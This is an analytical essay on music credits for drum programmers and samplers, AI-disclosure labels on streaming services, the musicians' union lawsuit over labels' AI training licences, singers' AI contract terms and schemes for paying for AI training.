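Prince used a Linn LM-1 drum machine on much of *1999*, but his credit for performing the album includes that work without mentioning it separately. The notes to *Thriller* list players song by song. They credit Ndugu Chancler with drums on "Billie Jean" but nobody with drums on the title track, so readers have to guess that a machine played them. Oddly, the same notes name a synthesiser programmer, although programming synthesisers and programming drums were much alike.

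By the time of "Red Rain" and "Bad", the programmer was credited separately from the drummer. Five records are too few to date the change, but the obvious reason for it is that programming had become a trade that producers hired people for, and a credit on a hit was the best advertisement a freelancer could get. The older practice of crediting Roger Linn for "drums", as on the Leon Russell album, gave other producers less information about what he could do.

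The new credit didn't extend to the person who had supplied the sounds. Art Wood's drum strokes are probably on at least two of these records, but neither lists him among the performers.

Producers have a good deal of say in how credits are assigned. *ContributorRole*, a list of roles published by the music data standards body DDEX, defines a studio producer's work as including assigning credits with the artist and supplying them to the label. A producer who also programmed the drums can therefore list that work separately or leave it inside "produced by".

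### What a sample credit records

A sample credit usually comes from the licence for the sample, which can specify a line for the sleeve. The line typically gives the old record's title, its artist, its writers and the company that owns it. A producer who hasn't cleared a sample has good reason not to credit it, because doing so would mean admitting the copying in print. Sleeve notes are therefore a more reliable record of licensed samples than of all the samples used.

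The sample credit names the people whose rights the label had to buy. A publisher that takes a share of the new composition needs its songwriter listed so that he gets paid, which is why Isaac Hayes became a co-writer of "Glory Box" without working with Portishead. The record company wants its artist's name and its own listed. Nobody in the deal needs the drummer's name, so a rapper who clears the "Funky Drummer" break may have to list James Brown as a writer, but not Clyde Stubblefield, who played it.

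If labels report players' names with the union's sampling fee, those names go to the fund and are not made public. With an interpolation, even the original artist's name can be left out of the credits, since only the songwriters have a claim.

### What a credit is worth

One part of the union's contract with the record companies puts something close to a price on a credit. It concerns albums made from film and television scores. The players have already earned a wage for recording the score, and the label owes them more when it releases the music as an album. Under the American Federation of Musicians' 2017–2020 agreement, the label can pay half of the usual scale wages on release and the rest as sales grow. If it names the musicians, it can pay less at the start, or nothing. For each $1,000 of scale wages, a player would have received these totals:

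| Copies sold | Half on release, no credits | A quarter on release, with credits | Nothing on release, with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | $250 | $0 |
| 20,000 | $500 | $250 | $500 |
| 40,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 60,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 120,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

A label that chose the last column prints its players' names and only delays their album wages if the album succeeds, but it pays them none if the album never reaches 15,000 copies. For an orchestra of eighty, that would save the label $40,000 at these rates. A label can also pay half on release and still print the credits, which avoids the final $200.

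The label must list the players by name and instrument, although it may group them, and also name the conductor, orchestrators and music copyists. It must print the union's name or logo. It must also print an approved name for the orchestra on the front or back cover, at least half as large as the composer's name, and send the union 75 copies. An honest mistake in the names isn't a breach if the label made a reasonable effort.

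To get the lower rates, the label only has to name the players from the largest session that supplied music for the album, so programmers could easily go uncredited. A programmer would qualify if she worked in the room with the orchestra. If she made the electronic percussion alone at home, the label could name eighty string and brass players and leave her out.

The clause also shows how credits became separated from the music. For a downloaded album, the label can put the names in a text file with the artwork, on the retailer's page, or on the film's website. In the last case, a listener would have to look up the film to find out who played.

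### From sleeve notes to data

Streaming made this worse, because albums no longer came with a sleeve. Digimuziek's *Spotify heeft een minpuntje weggewerkt* (2026), a post on a Dutch blog about streaming, complains that Spotify's credits were minimal for years and left out details such as who played bass or drums. The blogger missed this information so much that he built a web tool to find it. He says Apple Music and Tidal already provided good credits, and that Spotify had quietly improved its credits by November 2026.

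A streaming service can only show the credits it receives. Record companies and distributors mostly send them in Electronic Release Notification (ERN), a format that DDEX maintains. An ERN message gives each contributor one or more roles from a standard list and can also name an instrument. The list defines a programmer as someone who uses electronic devices, such as sequencers, "to generate sounds of musical Instruments". "Programming engineer", who looks after digital recorders and workstations, and "musician", who performs a work vocally or instrumentally, are separate roles.

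Older versions of the format did not link a performer's instruments to their roles. If one person played guitar and programmed the drums on a song, the label could send the roles "musician" and "programmer" and the instrument "guitar", but not which role the guitar belonged to. DDEX's *Roles and instrumentation in performances* explains that version 4.4 fixes this by tying each instrument to a role. Labels can also send a line of free text for display. DDEX's *Role code synonyms and credits* gives the example "Johnny on the fiddle", which a service should show to listeners even though the database records a violin. A label could use the same field for "LinnDrum programming".

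Each company that handles the credits can still limit which roles it accepts. YouTube accepts only some of DDEX's roles, including "programmer". Sundesire Media, a distributor, lists "Programming" among its performer roles and says it covers drum parts, synthesisers, samples and effects. A drum programmer can therefore now have a standard credit on a new release, but for a record from 1985, someone has to type in the credit from the sleeve, if it was printed there.

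DDEX has another standard, Recording Information Notification, for collecting names and roles at the recording session. Venable (2026) describes an argument for going further and having music software log who contributed, which AI models they used and which licensed material went in, as they work. These logs would be far more reliable than a producer's memory on release day, but they would record the work of a programmer who enters the drum hits more accurately than that of a singer who hums the rhythm to her from across the room.

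### Whether programming is a performance

A credit can bring money if the role counts as a performance, as programming does in Britain. The licensing body PPL divides studio work into payable and non-payable roles. PPL's *Performer Roles* (2025) defines payable roles as generally those that make an audible contribution to the finished recording, and lists the programmer among its electronic roles.

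The same test applies to producers. A producer who programs the hi-hats has made an audible contribution and can claim as a performer. If he made no audible contribution, PPL's *Eligible Studio Producer Form* (2019) allows a claim only if he conducted another performer, or gave similar musical direction, during the recording of a live performance. A producer who guides a drummer through a take might therefore qualify, but one who asks a programmer for a busier pattern probably wouldn't, because no live performance is taking place.

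Performers in Britain also have a legal right to be identified, according to the government guide *Performers' rights*. They generally have to assert it, and they can sign it away. If a court took the same view of programming as PPL does, a drum programmer would have that right too. American copyright law gives musicians no similar right.

In the United States, SoundExchange collects royalties from internet radio and similar services, and passes the session players' share to the unions' fund. The statute gives that share to musicians who have "performed on" recordings and doesn't mention programming, so it leaves open whether programmers qualify. The AFM's definition would clearly include them, and the AFM helps run the fund, so it would be strange for the fund to exclude programmers. A producer or engineer can also be paid from the featured artist's share if the artist tells SoundExchange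 to pay them.

### The first AI disclosures

DDEX extended the same standards to AI before the trade bodies proposed their labels. In an April 2025 statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization, DDEX said it had updated its standards so that a sender could indicate whether AI had generated the music totally, partially or not at all. DDEX calls this signal very simple for now. Another new field records whether AI developers may train on the recording. Sound Credit, which sells crediting software, explains that ERN 4.3.2 uses the values "All", "Partly" and "None" and also lets a sender describe particular contributions.

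Spotify built its AI credits on this. We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026) reports that a trial began on 16 April 2026 with the distributor DistroKid. Each role is credited separately, so a song can have a human singer and an AI instrumentalist. Spotify accepts an AI credit only if AI generated the whole part, so a drummer who generated a beat and then replaced half of it by hand would have no AI credit to declare. Artists don't have to disclose their use of AI, labels don't have to update old releases, and during the trial the credits appear only on mobile phones.

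Apple Music introduced tags for AI use in artwork, tracks, compositions and videos in March 2026. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* noted that the tags were voluntary at first. In August, Apple told its suppliers that they would have to tag anything in which AI had created "a material portion of the content". Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) says that listeners would see "Made With AI" labels later in the year.

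### "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted"

On 10 July 2026, the RIAA, which represents American record companies, and the IFPI, its international counterpart, proposed that all the services use the same two labels. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) lists three associations of independent record labels, the Grammys and the singers' union SAG-AFTRA among the backers. It doesn't list the AFM, whose members include drummers.

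A recording is labelled "AI-Generated" if generative AI made all of its creative elements or "the primary portion" of them. The announcement's examples are an AI lead vocal, an AI "key instrumental performance", and music that comes entirely from a prompt. "AI-Assisted" means that humans substantially created the recording, including performing "the lead vocal and primary instruments", but used generative AI for some expressive elements. The labels don't cover lyrics, composition, videos or cover art.

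The suggested icons are a capital "AI" for generated music and a lower-case "ai" for assisted music. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* compares them with the warning labels for explicit lyrics. On a phone, a listener could easily miss the difference between the two icons, or not know what it meant. Even a press report, ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026), misdescribed "AI-Generated" as a label for tracks produced entirely from a text prompt, which leaves out two of the three official examples.

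The scheme is voluntary, and ArtistDirect reported a week later that no streaming service had committed to it. Suno, a company whose software generates songs, supported transparency but said that artists and services should decide how to disclose AI use. The announcement says the AI labels will rely on metadata, which normally comes from the record company or distributor, but doesn't explain who will check that metadata.

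Deezer runs software to detect AI-generated audio and reported that such tracks made up 44% of new music delivered to it in April 2026. Offstep, a distributor that asks artists to choose between four levels of AI use, says it may compare their answers with an automated analysis of the audio. These tools should work best on fully AI-generated tracks. AI drums under human vocals and instruments are presumably harder to detect, especially if a producer has processed them further. When a recording mixes AI and human parts, the label's accuracy will probably depend on the uploader's honesty.

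Spotify's other measure, the "AI Persona" badge, doesn't help with mixed recordings either. Gomez Sarmiento (2026) explains in *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* that the badge applies to an artist's profile instead of a track. A real singer who uses AI drums isn't posing as someone else, so the badge wouldn't apply.

### A human singer with AI-generated drums

Suppose a singer records her own vocal, friends play guitar and bass, and software generates the drum track as finished audio from a short written description. Compared with a version where she programs a drum machine, the schemes would treat this song as follows.

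| Scheme | AI-generated drums | Drum machine |
|---|---|---|
| RIAA and IFPI labels | "AI-Generated" if the drums are a key performance; otherwise "AI-Assisted" | No label |
| DDEX field | "Partly" | "None" |
| Spotify AI credits | Optional AI credit for the drums | Ordinary credit |
| Apple Music tags | Required if the drums are a material portion | No tag |

Under the July labels, the result depends on whether drums are a "key" or "primary" instrument. They aren't on a piano ballad with a soft beat in the last chorus, so that song is "AI-Assisted". They almost certainly are on a dance track or a rap record, so that song is "AI-Generated", the same label given to a song that nobody sang or played on. The second example is enough by itself to produce this result, which fits badly with the main definition, because drums alone are hardly the primary portion of a song that also has a human vocal,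 guitar and bass. The singer might reasonably object to the label, but her drummer might reply that he has lost the session either way, and that it would be wrong to treat drums as a detail in most pop music since 1980.

Spotify's approach describes this song much better because it puts the disclosure next to the drums and leaves the singer's credit unchanged. Its weakness is that using it is voluntary.

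The choice of label already matters in Australia. Since the chart dated 31 August 2026, the industry body ARIA has excluded AI-generated tracks from its charts, using the July definitions. *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the change followed a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, which reached number two and spent 16 weeks in the top 20. The vocals alone would make that record "AI-Generated", so the case doesn't show how ARIA would treat a track where only the drums were AI-generated. But a producer with a human singer and AI drums now has a reason to argue that drums are not a primary instrument.

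Drum machines don't need an AI label because they don't use generative AI. Offstep says explicitly that traditional instruments and music software don't count. The usual justification is that a person decides where each hit falls, which is true of Prince at his LM-1 but less true of someone who picks a preset bossa nova or drags in a loop from a sample library. A musician who generates fifty drum tracks, chooses one and edits it may have made more decisions than either of them, yet she is the only one who needs a label. A better argument for the distinction is where the sounds come from. A Linn machine plays strokes that a few drummers recorded for the purpose, while an AI model may have learned from the work of thousands of people who never agreed to it.

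The condition for "AI-Assisted" is also hard to apply to songs that use drum machines. A song might have a human singer, a programmed beat and AI-generated backing vocals. If programming counts as performing, as PPL and the AFM hold, humans performed the primary instruments and the song is "AI-Assisted". If it doesn't, nobody performed the drums and the song fits neither definition.

The labels also treat sounds and notes differently. If software generates a drum part as audio, the definitions cover it. If software writes the same part as a list of MIDI notes and an ordinary drum machine plays them, the producer can say that AI helped only with the composition, which the labels don't yet cover. The second version would then need no label, even if it sounded identical to the first.

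Musicians have sometimes preferred to label what they didn't use. Rage Against the Machine's first album, from 1992, has a note saying that the band used no samples, keyboards or synthesisers. A band could make a similar statement about AI today without waiting for agreement on what counts as a primary instrument, though listeners would again have to trust the band.

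## Session musicians, singers and the labels' AI licences

In late 2025 Universal and Warner, two of the three major record companies, settled lawsuits against AI music companies and licensed recordings to them. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued both labels in June 2026 for not paying the session musicians on those recordings. The union relies on one clause of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), and the labels respond that the clause sets no price for AI. By early December no ruling had been reported, nor any result from separate talks on a new agreement. Singers have had AI terms in their own contract since 2024, but these mainly cover artificial voices on new records rather than training AI on old ones.

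### The settlements with Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio sell software that turns a short written description into a finished song. The three major labels sued both companies on 24 June 2024 for copying recordings to train their software. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) includes some of the labels' evidence. One prompt, for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer, produced 29 outputs that the labels compared to Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Other outputs resembled Michael Jackson's "Billie Jean", so the software had presumably learned from Ndugu Chancler's drumming as well as Jackson's singing.

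By September 2026 the three labels had taken different courses, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*.

| Label | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled October 2025 | No settlement |
| Warner | Settled November 2025 | Settled November 2025 |
| Sony | No settlement | No settlement |

Universal and Udio agreed to build a licensed music platform together. Suno bought the concert-listing service Songkick from Warner as part of their deal. The labels have not published the sums or the contracts. From press reports and the labels' announcements, the union believes that the labels received money for past copying, granted licences covering both past and future training, and will earn more as the AI companies keep using the recordings.

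A training licence can cover very many recordings. The labels suing Suno first sued over 560 recordings, and in May 2026 they asked the court to add another 61,026 after learning that Suno had used millions of theirs.

The best evidence about artists' consent is Udio's planned service, reportedly called Starstruck. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner over Suno* explains that the service will let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks based on particular artists and recordings, but only if those artists have opted in. The rights holders, not the fans, will reportedly own the results. Featured artists therefore seem to have a choice about appearing on the service, but it is less clear whether they can also keep their recordings out of the training. There is no sign that either label consulted session players at all.

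Even less is known about how the income is shared. Universal says its AI licences ensure that artists and songwriters get paid, but it has published no percentage. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) contradicts Universal, stating without a source that labels keep all the proceeds of such deals. The union says session musicians have received nothing, and the labels respond that the contract doesn't yet entitle them to anything.

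### How the new-use clause works

Article 21(a) of the SRLA covers new uses, in which a label uses a record for a purpose outside the agreement. It applies to any recording made under the agreement or its predecessors since January 1954. The wording that the American Federation of Musicians quotes in court is the same as in its 2017–2020 edition of the agreement.

Under the clause, a label pays musicians as if they had recorded the music for its new use. If a label licenses a 1985 record for a film, for example, it pays the players on the record what the AFM's agreement on film music wages would require today for the same session. This includes pension contributions but not health contributions. The size of the licence fee does not normally affect the payment.

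The clause also requires notice of any new use. The label "must first" tell the union which records are involved and what they will be used for. On the standard form, the label gives the artists' names, the recording date, the date of the licence and the licensee's contact details.

The AFM argues that generative AI is plainly a purpose the SRLA doesn't cover, so the labels should have notified the union and owe the musicians money. The claim applies to everyone who "rendered services" in the recording. That would include a drum programmer, because the SRLA counts her as an instrumental musician, but not Art Wood, who recorded his drum strokes for a machine rather than for any of the records made with it.

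Under Article 24, a label remains responsible for meeting the clause even when a licensee does the training, unless the licensee signs a form taking over the label's obligations or is already bound by the AFM agreement for the new purpose. Getting Udio to sign the form would only have moved the dispute to Udio, because the form repeats the same payment formula.

The AFM is suing only for breach of contract. It wants damages, legal fees and a declaration that the labels broke the agreement, but it has not asked the court to stop the licences. That is probably realistic, because Article 26 gives the label ownership of the musicians' work. The union accepts that the labels could license the recordings and disputes only whether they could do so without notice or pay.

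### Whether a missing rate means no payment

Universal calls Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". Its lawyers argued that the clause converts a price set in another AFM agreement, and that the labels owe nothing because no such agreement sets one for AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit over Udio AI deal*. At a hearing on 21 July, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that the SRLA has no rate for AI and that no other AFM agreement covers it.

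The labels have the better reading on the amount of payment. The clause defines the payment only by reference to "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" and has no fallback if no such agreement exists. It doesn't promise a reasonable fee or a share of the income, so a judge who ordered the labels to pay would have to choose an amount that neither side had agreed to.

But on Universal's account, a clause written for uses that the SRLA doesn't cover oddly pays nothing for the uses that nobody foresaw. A label would gain most from a new technology by licensing its catalogue before the union had time to negotiate an agreement. The labels could answer that musicians were never meant to have a claim on every future invention, and that the parties wrote the clause for established trades such as film and television, where other producers were already hiring union players.

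At the hearing, Judge Edgardo Ramos summarised Universal's position as a duty to work out with the AFM or the artists how far they should benefit, and Universal's lawyer agreed. Article 21(a) contains no such duty. American labour law does require the labels to bargain with the union over pay, but both labels had granted their licences before the hearing.

An agreement outside the record business could also close the gap. If the AFM signed one for musicians hired to record training material, Article 21(a) would have a rate to convert, even on Universal's reading. The union's film and television contracts already include compensation for some uses of AI, according to *The American Federation of Musicians AFM Ratifies Contract*, an announcement from the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios. Asad's concession suggests that those terms don't cover training a model on old records.

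### Video games and musical toys

The labels and the union have dealt with unforeseen uses before by writing exceptions to the general rule into Article 21. Two of these exceptions help test each side's reading.

A label that licenses a record for a video game owes 3% of the fee if it is a flat fee below $30,000. Two-thirds of that goes to the union's pension fund and one-third to the Music Performance Trust Fund (MPTF), which pays for free concerts. If the fee is $30,000 or more, the label pays each session player on the record $198, plus a pension contribution and extra for leaders, doubling and overdubs. A label that licenses a record for a digital chip in a consumer product, such as a toy that plays a song, owes 3% of what it earns from the licence. Two-thirds of this goes to the Special Payments Fund and the rest to the MPTF.

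Warner's lawyer told the court that the video game terms, and similar ones for foreign licences, came out of a dispute over whether any existing AFM agreement applied. The two sides settled it by bargaining. This history helps the labels, because it suggests that a use without a clear rate had to wait for negotiation. The lawyer also called the earlier dispute "dissimilar", presumably because the union argued then that an agreement applied, whereas it now admits that none does.

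The wording of the exceptions helps the union. The video game terms set the amount of "the payment required by paragraph 21", as if Article 21 already required one. The parties also wrote these terms as exceptions to Article 21(a). That would be a strange way to add a payment if none was already owed, although the wording could simply reflect a compromise in which neither side gave up its position.

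A clause on mobile apps, which set a rate of 3% and was due to expire on 31 January 2020, supports the same conclusion. On Universal's reading, the union had agreed that the labels might owe nothing for apps after that date unless another AFM agreement covered them. It seems more likely that the union expected to rely on a general right to be paid. This inference is not strong, because the union may have thought that another of its agreements applied, or may have counted on renewing the clause.

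The choice of rate would matter a great deal. Suppose a label licenses 1,000 recordings for training and receives $10 million. Each recording took one three-hour session with four hired players, one of them as leader. At 2026 wages, the SRLA's existing rates would produce these payments:

| Rate applied | Total | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A new recording session | $2,785,450 | The players, including pension contributions |
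| The sampling fee | $400,000 | The players |
| The video game rate | $300,000 | The pension fund and the MPTF |
| The consumer chip rate | $300,000 | The Special Payments Fund and the MPTF |
| Universal's reading | $0 | Nobody, until the two sides agree a rate |

The first row shows why a label would resist paying session wages for training: the bill depends on how many people played, not on what the licence earned. If the label had received only $2 million for the same recordings, it would owe the musicians more than that. Session wages are reasonable when a label licenses one song for one film, but they work badly when it licenses a whole catalogue.

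A percentage avoids this problem, but money from the existing percentages would not go to the people whose recordings trained the model. Small video game payments go to no particular musician, and the chip money joins the general pool, which the Special Payments Fund divides according to recent union wages. The reason given in the agreement is to spare the fund from having to identify players. A drummer who retired in 2015 would get nothing from the pool, however many of her recordings Udio used.

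### Sampling, notice and the wait for a ruling

The AFM answered the labels' motions to dismiss on 4 September. It argued that at this stage it only had to show that Article 21(a) was open to more than one interpretation and that its own was plausible, not that its reading was the best one.

The union also claimed to have found a rate that applies. The SRLA's sampling terms cover putting part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song, and the union argued that this describes some of what the AI companies do. The terms could well apply to Udio's planned "Remix" mode, if a fan's remix keeps some of the original sound. They fit training poorly, because a model can produce a new drum part without playing back any of an old one. Winning this point might not bring in much money, because the fee for the first sample from a recording is only $400.

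At the July hearing the union had also argued that AI outputs may end up in streaming or film, which already have rates. That is in tension with its main claim that AI is a purpose the SRLA does not cover. But lawyers may argue in the alternative, and the two claims are compatible if training is one use and releasing the output is another.

The notice claim is stronger than any of these. Article 21(a) does not make the duty to notify depend on whether a rate exists, so a label could owe no money and still have to identify the recordings. The union pointed out that, on the labels' reading, a company could escape liability for failing to give notice by never giving it. Article 24, which the union's complaint doesn't rely on, would also support the union. It requires labels to report licences to the AFM and the two funds within sixty days, listing the recordings and their intended use, and it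 is not limited to new uses. A label that fails to report by mistake has not broken Article 24 if it corrects the failure promptly once the union complains.

A list of the licensed recordings would be useful even without a payment. The AFM can't tell its members whether their work trained Suno or Udio, or estimate what they might be owed, until it knows what the labels licensed. It is also hard to bargain over a price without knowing whether the licences covered thousands of union recordings or hundreds of thousands.

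The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy. In 2024 the labels told courts that AI companies were replacing human artists and diluting the royalties those artists shared, and a year later they licensed recordings to the same companies. This account of the labels' conduct is hard to dispute, but it does little to help a judge interpret Article 21(a). The labels' 2024 argument was also mostly about royalties, which session musicians don't receive.

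Ramos seemed to see merit in both sides' arguments. He asked Universal, which was presumably benefiting from the licences, why it shouldn't pay the music's authors. He also compared AI training to rap sampling, a new use that he said unions, artists and labels had eventually dealt with by negotiation, and asked why this case was different.

This time, the union has sampling as a warning, because musicians got a fee for it only after producers had made many of the best-known sample-based records. Each new record that used a sample required another licence, so even a late agreement covered most future uses. An AI company may need the recordings only while it trains its models, although the union believes that the labels will keep earning from these deals. If most of the money comes at the start, musicians will lose more of it with each month of negotiation.

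The parties were due to finish their written arguments on 11 September, and Houghton reported four days later that Ramos was considering them. No decision had been reported by early December. Ramos had stayed discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so the licences remained secret. If he lets the case continue, the union may get to see the licences. He could also dismiss the claim for payment and keep the claim about notice, which would give the union the list of recordings but leave the price to the negotiators.

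### Consent, credit and compensation

The labels would prefer to settle everything in those negotiations. Warner accused the AFM of using the lawsuit to put a "judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", and Universal said the union had chosen to sue in the middle of bargaining. The AFM replied that it had no alternative because the SRLA has no arbitration procedure. The 2017–2020 text supports this, as it provides only for a meeting each October to try to resolve disputes.

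The last SRLA expired on 31 January 2026, and the parties extended its wage rates to 31 July, according to the American Federation of Musicians. The licences predate the expiry, so the expiry should not affect the union's claim that the licences broke the agreement. Warner's lawyer told the court that the two sides had exchanged proposals on pay for AI by July and planned to meet again in the first week of August.

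The American Federation of Musicians launched a public campaign on 20 October and was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November. Its website *Human Made Human Paid* sums up its demands in three slogans: "No replication without authorization!", "We should be named if our work is used to train!" and "If AI learns, we should earn!" No outcome of the November talks was public by early December.

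The slogan on consent refers to replication, which suggests copying a particular player, but the demand behind it is broader. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) reports that the union wants musicians to be able to refuse any use of their music for training. That would be a large change from Article 26, under which a session player gives up control of the recording, and it would be hard to apply to old records. If ten people played on a song in 1975, the contract would have to say whether one refusal was enough to withdraw it, and who decides for players who have died or can't be found.

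The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), an article on an artists' rights blog, offers a legal basis for the demand. It argues that a label can own a recording without owning the performers' rights of publicity, which protect a person's name, voice and other marks of identity from commercial use. Software that imitates a recognisable performer would then need more than a copyright licence from the label. The argument is good for a famous singer, as the Bette Midler case showed, but much weaker for a session drummer, because the public would have to recognise her playing. It also fits an output that imitates someone better than it fits training, where each of millions of recordings contributes only a little.

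A simple form of credit would be easier to grant. The notice form already has a field for the names of the artists on each licensed recording, and the union's session reports usually list everyone else, so a label could publish the names of the people whose work it had licensed for training. The list would be very long and few listeners would read it, but musicians could look themselves up.

The union wants payment both when AI companies use the recordings and when labels license them. The SRLA makes it difficult to start with a generous deal at one company because, under the 2017–2020 agreement, if the AFM gives any record company different terms, the others can claim those terms too. A small label that agreed to pay for training might set a useful example, but if the AFM gave it a low rate, Universal could claim that rate too.

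The union's traditional tactic, the strike, is also less effective against AI licences. When its members stopped recording in 1942, the labels eventually ran short of new songs. A strike in 2026 would still hurt labels that need live players for new records, but it wouldn't withdraw old recordings from Suno or Udio.

### What singers agreed in 2024

Singers reached an agreement on AI before the labels had licensed anything to Suno or Udio. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiates a separate contract with the labels, the Sound Recordings Code, which covers featured artists and session singers. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a bulletin for members, summarises the AI terms in the version that runs from 2021 to the end of 2026.

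Under SAG-AFTRA's Code, the words "artist", "singer" and "royalty artist" refer only to humans, so a label can't treat a machine as the singer. The AFM's definition of a musician includes anyone who makes a computer play, so it protects the person operating the computer.

The most detailed terms concern digital replicas, which imitate the voice of a particular artist. A label needs the artist's consent before releasing a recording that uses one. It must ask in a document separate from the recording contract and describe the intended use in reasonable detail. It generally needs new consent for each project. An exception with its own rules covers high-earning artists who sell assets such as a catalogue. If an artist died without giving consent, the label must ask the estate or another representative.

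If someone disputes the consent, the remedy is to take the track down, and the label can owe damages if it doesn't do so promptly. A featured artist receives whatever her royalty contract provides. A session singer gets at least the payment for three sides per project (a side is roughly one song) and can negotiate for more. If the label wants to record her to build the replica, it must give her 48 hours' notice and pay for the session as working time. Percussionists and trumpeters whose notes were secretly sampled in the 1980s had no such protection.

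These terms depend on identifying whose voice it is. The Code has separate terms for a purely synthetic voice, made with generative AI. When a label releases a song with such a voice, it pays streaming money into the singers' Sound Recordings Distribution Fund "as though a human performer had voiced the track". If it licenses the song for another medium, it must notify the union, supply specified information and negotiate over payment in good faith. This duty to negotiate closely resembles the one Universal told Judge Ramos it owed the AFM, but the singers have theirs in writing. Each label must also meet the union twice a year, if asked, to discuss its plans for generative AI.

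### Paying for training and paying for output

Based on its reading of the SRLA, the AFM wants payment when past performances are used to train an AI model, while the terms in SAG-AFTRA's bulletin require payment when a synthetic performance appears on a label's record.

| Event | Instrumentalists, on the AFM's reading | Singers |
|---|---|---|
| A label licenses old recordings for training | Notice and payment | No specific payment |
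| A label releases a song with a wholly synthetic performance | No specific payment | Streaming money for the fund |
| A Suno subscriber uploads a generated song | No payment | No payment |

Paying on output is much simpler to run. The label knows which records it has released and how often people stream them, and nobody has to find out which of a million recordings the model was trained on. The payments continue for as long as people play the song. They also directly address the loss of work, because they are due when a label uses software where it might have hired a singer.

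The bulletin's streaming rule doesn't cover what a label earns from AI songs it didn't release. If Warner licenses a session singer's old recordings to Suno and a subscriber uses Suno to make a hit, the rule does not apply, because Warner didn't release the song. A payment for training would give performers a share of the licence money whatever happened to the outputs. It would require a list of recordings and an agreed price, neither of which the AFM has been able to get.

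Starstruck could fall between the two. Fans will make the tracks, but the rights holders will reportedly own them. If a label released a track with a purely synthetic voice, it should owe money to the singers' fund. If the track only played inside Udio's service, the label could argue that it hadn't released anything. The label might also owe nothing for a song that combined a synthetic lead with one human backing singer, depending on how strictly the full contract defines "purely synthetic".

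The streaming payment also doesn't make a synthetic singer as expensive as a human one. The bulletin requires the label to pay as though someone had sung, but it mentions no session fee for a synthetic voice. The AFM's rule for drum machines was stricter in this respect, since a label that replaced a drummer with a programmer still owed a full wage, though not to the drummer. If a rule like SAG-AFTRA's had covered drums in 1982, a label would have paid into a drummers' fund whenever it released a record with a LinnDrum and no drummer.

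The singers' terms may change soon, because the contract ends on 31 December 2026. SAG-AFTRA (2026) told members in the spring that it was preparing to negotiate the next Sound Recordings Code in August. No news of a new agreement had appeared by early December. If the contract expires first, American labour law generally requires the labels to keep most of its terms while they bargain, so singers would probably not lose the AI protections immediately.

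## Tracing, pooling and licensing in AI-generated music

When a producer samples a record, the record's owner can point to the copied passage. An AI-generated song usually contains no copied passage, because the software learned from a very large number of recordings. Researchers can estimate how much one recording influenced a generated song, but in tests up to November 2026 the estimates were still rough. Companies are building payment schemes on these estimates anyway, and Warner agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel, one of the firms that do this tracing. The simpler options are to pay the same amount for every training recording or to pool the money. The choice matters a lot to session musicians, because only a pool can pay players whom nobody has identified.

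### Whether AI generation is sampling

Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who has cleared samples for more than thirty years, wrote in a 2026 opinion piece for Music Business Worldwide that "AI is sampling." She argues that AI can only rework the music in its training data, so its songs stay tied to that music just as a sample-based record is to its sources. AI companies could use the system that already exists for samples, either getting permission from the owners of the recording and composition copyrights or using catalogues cleared in advance, like Tracklib's.

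Mannis-Gardner points out that M.I.A.'s "Paper Planes" would have no beat without its sample of the Clash. Few AI-generated songs depend on a single source. Removing one recording from the millions used to train Suno would probably change a given song very little. Mannis-Gardner admits that it is often unclear how much of any track went into an output, but she calls this "the one hiccup". That understates the problem, because the price of a sample licence and the division of the new song both depend on knowing what the producer took.

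Her argument is stronger when the software repeats a song that people know. An ice-dancing pair at the 2026 Winter Olympics performed to an AI-generated track with lyrics much like Bon Jovi's. It replaced an earlier AI track that had taken several lines from the New Radicals' "You Get What You Give". Musicologize's *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* explains why famous songs are the most likely to resurface. A training set gathered from the internet might include a little-known song once, but it contains "Johnny B. Goode" many times, in covers, live versions, karaoke tracks and video lessons, all with the same riff.

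Suno rejects the comparison with sampling, saying that its tool "exclusively generates new sounds, rather than stitching together samples" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide, *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*). Suno (2025) told a Massachusetts court that a new recording infringes an older one only if it "borrows the actual sounds of the original". This rule, from section 114(b), is the one that lets a producer hire musicians to replay a passage.

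Suno's argument is good, but it covers only outputs and only the copyright in recordings. A generated song that repeats a melody or lyrics might still need the publisher's permission. Suno also had to copy the recordings to train on them, whatever its software later produced.

On 20 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the country singer Tony Justice's proposed class action against Suno continue. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*, Justice had not identified any output that copied his own songs, but he and his co-plaintiffs gave about 100 examples of output that resembled other people's songs. Saylor thought it plausible that Suno had produced something similar to Justice's songs too, and left the proof for later. Musicologize doubts this inference, because software that can reproduce "Johnny B. Goode"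 has not necessarily memorised a song with far fewer copies in circulation.

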